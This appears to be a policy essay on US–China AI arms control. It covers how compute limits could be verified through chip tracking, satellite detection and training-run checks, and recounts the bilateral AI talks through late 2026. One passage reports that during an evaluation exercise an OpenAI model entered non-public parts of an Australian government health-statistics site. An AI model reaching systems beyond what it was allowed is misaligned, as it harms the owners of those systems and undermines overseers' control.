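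The cartel would help limit autonomous drones but would do less to prevent a bid for strategic monopoly. A watermark identifies a system as military, but unmarked systems may also be dangerous, since a company could begin an intelligence recursion using only civilian systems. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their plan works only if reaching AGI first does not give a state an overwhelming advantage, because otherwise the temptation to cheat would be too strong.

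Their argument about the dead zone also applies mainly to agreements that ban military uses and allow civilian ones. If two states limited all very large training runs, inspectors would not have to know whether a model was for military or civilian use. They would still have to enter buildings full of secrets, but that problem is closer to the one states managed with aircraft and artillery. However, such a limit would also stop civilian projects, some of them very valuable.

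### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is the most detailed recent assessment of such limits. It divides verification into three tasks: finding chips a state has not declared, tracking new chips as factories make them, and checking what declared chips are doing.

Tracking new chips looks the most manageable. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could halt production as a last resort. Tracking would be much harder if China built a complete chip industry of its own and refused inspectors in its factories.

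Epoch AI's data identify the owners of 15.7 million of 20.2 million existing advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Far fewer chips have been located. Epoch AI has identified the sites of about 15 per cent of them, although it looked only for large data centres.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Smaller data centres have the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But Koopmanschap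 and Barten could not rule out that a government making a serious effort could hide sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

Whether that matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals they compared would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The table shows how long a run of each size would take if every H100 did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed.

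| Banned size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Satellites would help greatly to enforce the highest limit, because a violator would need a very large site for most of a year. They would be nearly useless for enforcing the lowest limit, which a violator could break within a month using a small data centre.

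Any fixed limit would also become less useful with time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations to train would, a little over six years later, take only 10²⁴. Negotiators would then have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make violations harder to find.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Known data centres pose a different problem because they can complete large runs quickly. Colossus 2 could in principle complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in less than a month, so an occasional visit of the kind the INF Treaty allowed could easily come too late. Inspectors would need to monitor such sites continuously.

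*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists as many as a hundred measures. It covers how to locate chips, confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and authenticate safety test results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines several kinds of check, including inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, features built into chips, and outside measurements of power use and network traffic. Several independent checks are safer than one because a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

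One promising way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it. The developer saves a copy of its model at regular intervals during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, which commits it to that record without revealing the model. Inspectors later choose some intervals at random, repeat the training on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the result matches the next fingerprint. If 5 per cent of the intervals had false records, checking 60 randomly chosen intervals would catch at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05. But the trusted computer would have to handle the developer's code and data, and the method cannot detect undeclared chips.

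An AI inspector might protect those secrets better than a human one. It could study the records inside a sealed computer, answer only yes or no to an agreed question, and then be erased. A year of monthly answers would carry at most 12 bits of information, while human inspectors remember whatever they see. Each government would first have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the AI and that false records could not fool it. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that such methods would protect a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

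The crudest methods are the closest to ready. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors in every declared data centre could prevent violations if they could cut the power whenever they had doubts. More sophisticated tools would let permitted work continue and keep secrets safer, but important parts remain unsolved. The study also covers only what is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hardest part of an agreement between rivals.

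None of these tools can measure a model's capabilities. The neutron detector worked because experts on both sides could agree on what its readings meant, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent. Researchers try to predict what a model will do from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

This is a serious problem for Hendrycks's proposal, because he most wants rivals to forgo a recursion. A recursion might consist of thousands of AIs doing research through modest experiments, with no single training run above the limit. To recognise it, inspectors would have to see whether people or AIs were choosing the experiments and writing the code, and the experiments and code are among a company's most valuable secrets. A limit on a company's total research compute would be easier to check, but it would only slow a recursion,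 not rule one out.

### The case against trying

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the "count-and-cap" approach of missile treaties does not suit AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They think neither inspections nor ceilings can work for computing time, the files that make up a trained model, or engineering talent. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument.

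They are right that limits on uses and on model files, which are easy to copy, would be hard to verify, but they are much less convincing about compute. They propose that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access, which also requires knowing where the chips are. They admit that current enforcement has gaps. But if Washington can track chips well enough to keep them from a rival, it could use much of the same information to check an agreement, and a rival that had signed one might let inspectors in.

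They also object that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own companies ignore it, and they cite the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. That record is a good reason to refuse agreements that rely on promises, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, but a weaker argument against agreements with effective monitoring of the kind that exposed the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

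Daley is more sympathetic to verification but doubts that better technology alone will solve the problem. No monitoring system can prove that a state has no secret project anywhere. Better analysis can also make inspection more threatening. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. A state that feared this would release less data. Its rival would then become more suspicious and ask for more access, which would give the first state more to fear.

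Domestic politics can make verification harder to agree on. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was a real possibility, though nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise reject it because a country might hide a data centre.

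Daley proposes something easier than a cap. The United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. Each would be less likely to be surprised by the other. Monitoring would have to work during training, because a state that learned of a violation only after its rival had trained and copied the model would get no useful warning.

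Even this could backfire if one side believed a monopoly was near. The leader would not want to give up the advantage of surprise, and a frightened rival might learn from an honest declaration when and where to attack. Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. His plan, like the AI cartel, is most likely to work if both governments expect any lead to be temporary.

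Engineers can work on that question without waiting for governments. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and its work shaped the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley suggests that AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists begin similar tests now, unofficially or in separate national exercises, to find out what each method detects and what sensitive information it exposes. They would have to work in much shorter cycles, because a method that took twenty years to perfect would probably check for the wrong thing by the time it was ready.

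## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold official talks about AI and to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. They have not agreed to limit either country's chips, training runs or weapons. Their presidents discussed further safeguards in Shenzhen in November 2026, but most of what the public knows about that conversation comes from American officials.

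### Geneva and Peru

The two governments first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023, in Woodside, California, and sent delegations to Geneva in May 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, which spoke to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally regards American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

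In public, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the talks produced no joint statement, shared project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

That November, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, takes this wording from the White House account. Under this agreement, AI could still help to detect an attack, choose targets or advise the person making the decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines and to bring in Britain, France and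 Russia, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Neither government can check whether the other is keeping this promise. But each has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so the temptation to cheat is probably small.

### The talks of 2026

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026. Then Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could break into the computer systems of governments, banks and hospitals, which alarmed officials in both governments. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two countries agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

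Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the aim of these talks was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. China's announcement did not give their scope. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. He and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the two teams at the first round in September.

Xi made a state visit to the United States later that month. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the list of results from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The ministry added that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

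The American text is nearly identical, except that it refers to "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses this term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human abilities. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Beijing replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and its own list still refers to AI.

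### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. This was a recommendation, similar to one he had made in September.

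The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on more than that. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. An autonomous drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but would be consistent with the second if a person had ordered the operation.

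No written statement released after the talks contained either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even the stricter version would leave open what it means for a human to be involved. An officer with ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation would be involved but would have little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces hope to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.

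On 20 November, Trump said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi were going to create "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not describe the guardrails or say when the two governments would negotiate them. Still, this was a change from September. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he had then been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But at the summit, he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

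It isn't clear whether officials held the round of talks they had planned for November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing the agenda. The presidents' meeting was a poor substitute, since it lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan.

| Meeting | What both governments acknowledge | What rests on one side's account |
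|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | They held talks | – |
| **Peru, November 2024** | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | They will start an AI dialogue | US: the aim is to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | US: Xi liked the term "super intelligence" |
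| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | AI was among the subjects they discussed | US: humans must be involved in military decisions, and there will be "joint guardrails" |

Beijing also says that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Washington accepted in September. Xi uses it to mean a relationship that consists mainly of cooperation, with competition kept within proper limits, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. This is much broader than what nuclear strategists mean by strategic stability, and a government could promise it without changing any of its weapons.

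### Confidence-building, not arms control

Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan argued that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They are meant to make each country more transparent to the other, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to escalate. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

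She is right about the measures she was judging. The 2024 nuclear statement comes a little closer to arms control, because it covers what the two countries may do with AI and not just how they communicate. The understanding that Bessent described would too, if China confirmed it. But neither is a binding agreement, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a person or a machine had made a decision inside a military headquarters.

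The obvious precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It connected two governments that controlled their own missiles and could recognise a nuclear crisis. The AI channel still has no definition of an incident and no known contact at either end. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

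An accident at OpenAI in June 2026 shows why these details matter. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how Washington or Beijing would convince its rival that a similar intrusion into the rival's infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

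A phone call might not be enough, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also have good reason to call and blame a runaway model, especially if it wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project without starting a war. The government receiving the call would want evidence, such as the model's activity records, but these would belong to a company that might not want to show them to a foreign power. The caller might not even know about the accident until the company reported it. An incident channel therefore needs rules on what companies must tell their own governments and how quickly, as well as a line between the two governments.

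A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further than the hotline because it set rules for how naval captains should behave. Washington and Beijing have published no such rules for AI. An equivalent might require companies to keep AI agents in training away from the other country's power grids and hospitals, or drones to keep a set distance from crewed ships. Trump's "joint guardrails" could turn out to be such rules.

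The United States and China already hold regular talks on avoiding accidents at sea, under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue on AI that draws on this experience. They find that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. However, China called off the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Beijing could just as easily suspend an AI dialogue during a dispute over Taiwan, when the two countries would need it most.

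### Why each side suspects the other

Many people in Beijing fear that talks about AI safety are another way of holding China back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned of this before the September talks, according to Catherine Thorbecke's Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. In July, Xi called for human control of AI and objected to countries overstretching the idea of national security. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is willing to exchange safety methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept a place in a risk assessment system that the United States designed alone.

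American actions have partly supported these fears. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and India, had also just signed a declaration on protecting their AI supply chains. Etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed "small circles" in AI.

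Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). American officials would probably agree. Bessent said in the interview where he announced the military understanding that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

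Policymakers in Washington mainly fear that an agreement would slow only the country in front. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that they had almost no interest in formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. The Los Angeles Times adds that China might claim to be weak to win concessions, and that Washington now believes some earlier agreements, including the one that brought China into the World Trade Organization, put American companies at a disadvantage. Some Americans also doubt that China is as uninterested in AGI as it appears. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, said that China had not fallen behind on purpose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, described the suspicion that China's focus on practical applications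 hides a secret programme "in the mountains somewhere".

An incident channel slows nobody, so the fear of slowing only the leader is a poor objection to it. That fear is a much stronger objection to some limits on AI itself. If a treaty capped training runs at the size of the largest American run so far, American companies could not go any larger, while Chinese companies could keep building larger models until they reached the same size. If the treaty instead froze the amount of compute each country could use for training, the United States would keep its roughly sixteenfold lead for as long as the treaty lasted. The United States could reasonably object that the first treaty favours China, and China could reasonably object that the second is a form of containment.

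China's interest in AI safety seems to have grown since Geneva. Thorbecke cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group, showing that Chinese researchers published about 60 per cent more papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy institute in Beijing, warned in May that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Chinese companies have been slower to change. Only five of the ten leading developers published safety test results with any model they released over the past year.

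### A shared interest in stopping others

Misuse by non-state actors may be the easiest subject to start with. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls it perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation and suggests beginning with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bessent's description of the talks in May also supports this view. In the 1960s, the superpowers likewise found it easier to restrict the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries than to limit their own.

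But an agreement to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists would burden the two sides less evenly than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The best freely downloadable models are Chinese, and anyone who has downloaded one can use it without the developer's permission. American companies mostly keep their strongest models on their own computers, where they can refuse or monitor customers. Chinese companies would therefore have to change much more than American ones. Cai has already warned that security should not become an all-purpose reason to restrict open models.

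China also presents itself as a champion of countries that neither lead in AI nor belong to American alliances. At a conference in Shanghai in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. China would find it awkward to justify to them a pact in which Washington and Beijing decided which models everyone else could have. Many smaller countries objected to the nuclear treaties for the same reason, but they had no other supplier of nuclear weapons, whereas they can already download good AI models.

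### How the politics differ from the Cold War

Private companies develop frontier AI, whereas governments ordered and owned the missiles that SALT I limited. Thorbecke argues that the strongest pressure on American AI companies comes from one another, although they often cite China as the reason they can't slow down. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, likewise describes two races, one between the countries and one among their companies. If China stopped work tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing for the same customers. An agreement to limit AI would therefore need domestic laws that bind these companies, and the Trump administration has so far been reluctant to support such laws.

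The companies might not all oppose such laws. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until developers had shared safety standards. Anthropic said in June that slowing down would probably be good but that a pause would be extremely hard to enforce. A company that wants to slow down but fears losing to its competitors would benefit from a rule that applied to all of them, and an agreement with China would remove one of the main arguments against such a rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that officials use the companies' technical knowledge in the talks while keeping the companies' own interests in mind.

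The American and Chinese economies also depend on each other far more than the American and Soviet ones did. This gives both governments more to lose from a breakdown, but it makes AI safety part of a larger negotiation. Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the AI talks, also handle trade. The September summit set up the incident channel and endorsed $30 billion of tariff cuts, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. China could ask for better chips in return for safety commitments, or the United States could threaten to suspend the AI talks over tariffs. Thorbecke therefore wants to keep the subjects separate. So far the AI talks have continued despite disputes over chips, and Xi still met Trump three days after the new export rule.

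The American lead over China in AI both helps and hinders agreement. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in that lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. The United States was also ahead of the Soviet Union when it signed the 1963 test ban, but SALT I had to wait for rough parity. If China caught up, it would have less to fear from a freeze, though American leaders might be less relaxed about talking.

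Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts for now, with red lines and restrictions on releasing models only after trust has grown. US–Soviet arms control followed roughly the same order, but it took almost nine years to get from the hotline to SALT I, more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. If either country could automate AI research within a few years, the two governments would have to move through these stages much faster than the superpowers did, or negotiate limits before they trusted each other.

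Fear could speed up agreement, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis. Mythos worried both governments enough to restart talks, but it did not bring them close to war. To their credit, the two countries agreed to set up an incident channel without first having such a crisis. Liao is pessimistic about going further, and expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces governments to reconsider.

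Even a severe crisis might not lead the United States and China to agree on limits to AI. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline but also built many more missiles. An AI disaster could also be harder for the two governments to learn from together. In 1962 both leaders knew whose missiles were in Cuba. If an AI system shut down a power grid, each government might spend the first days trying to find out whether the other had ordered it.
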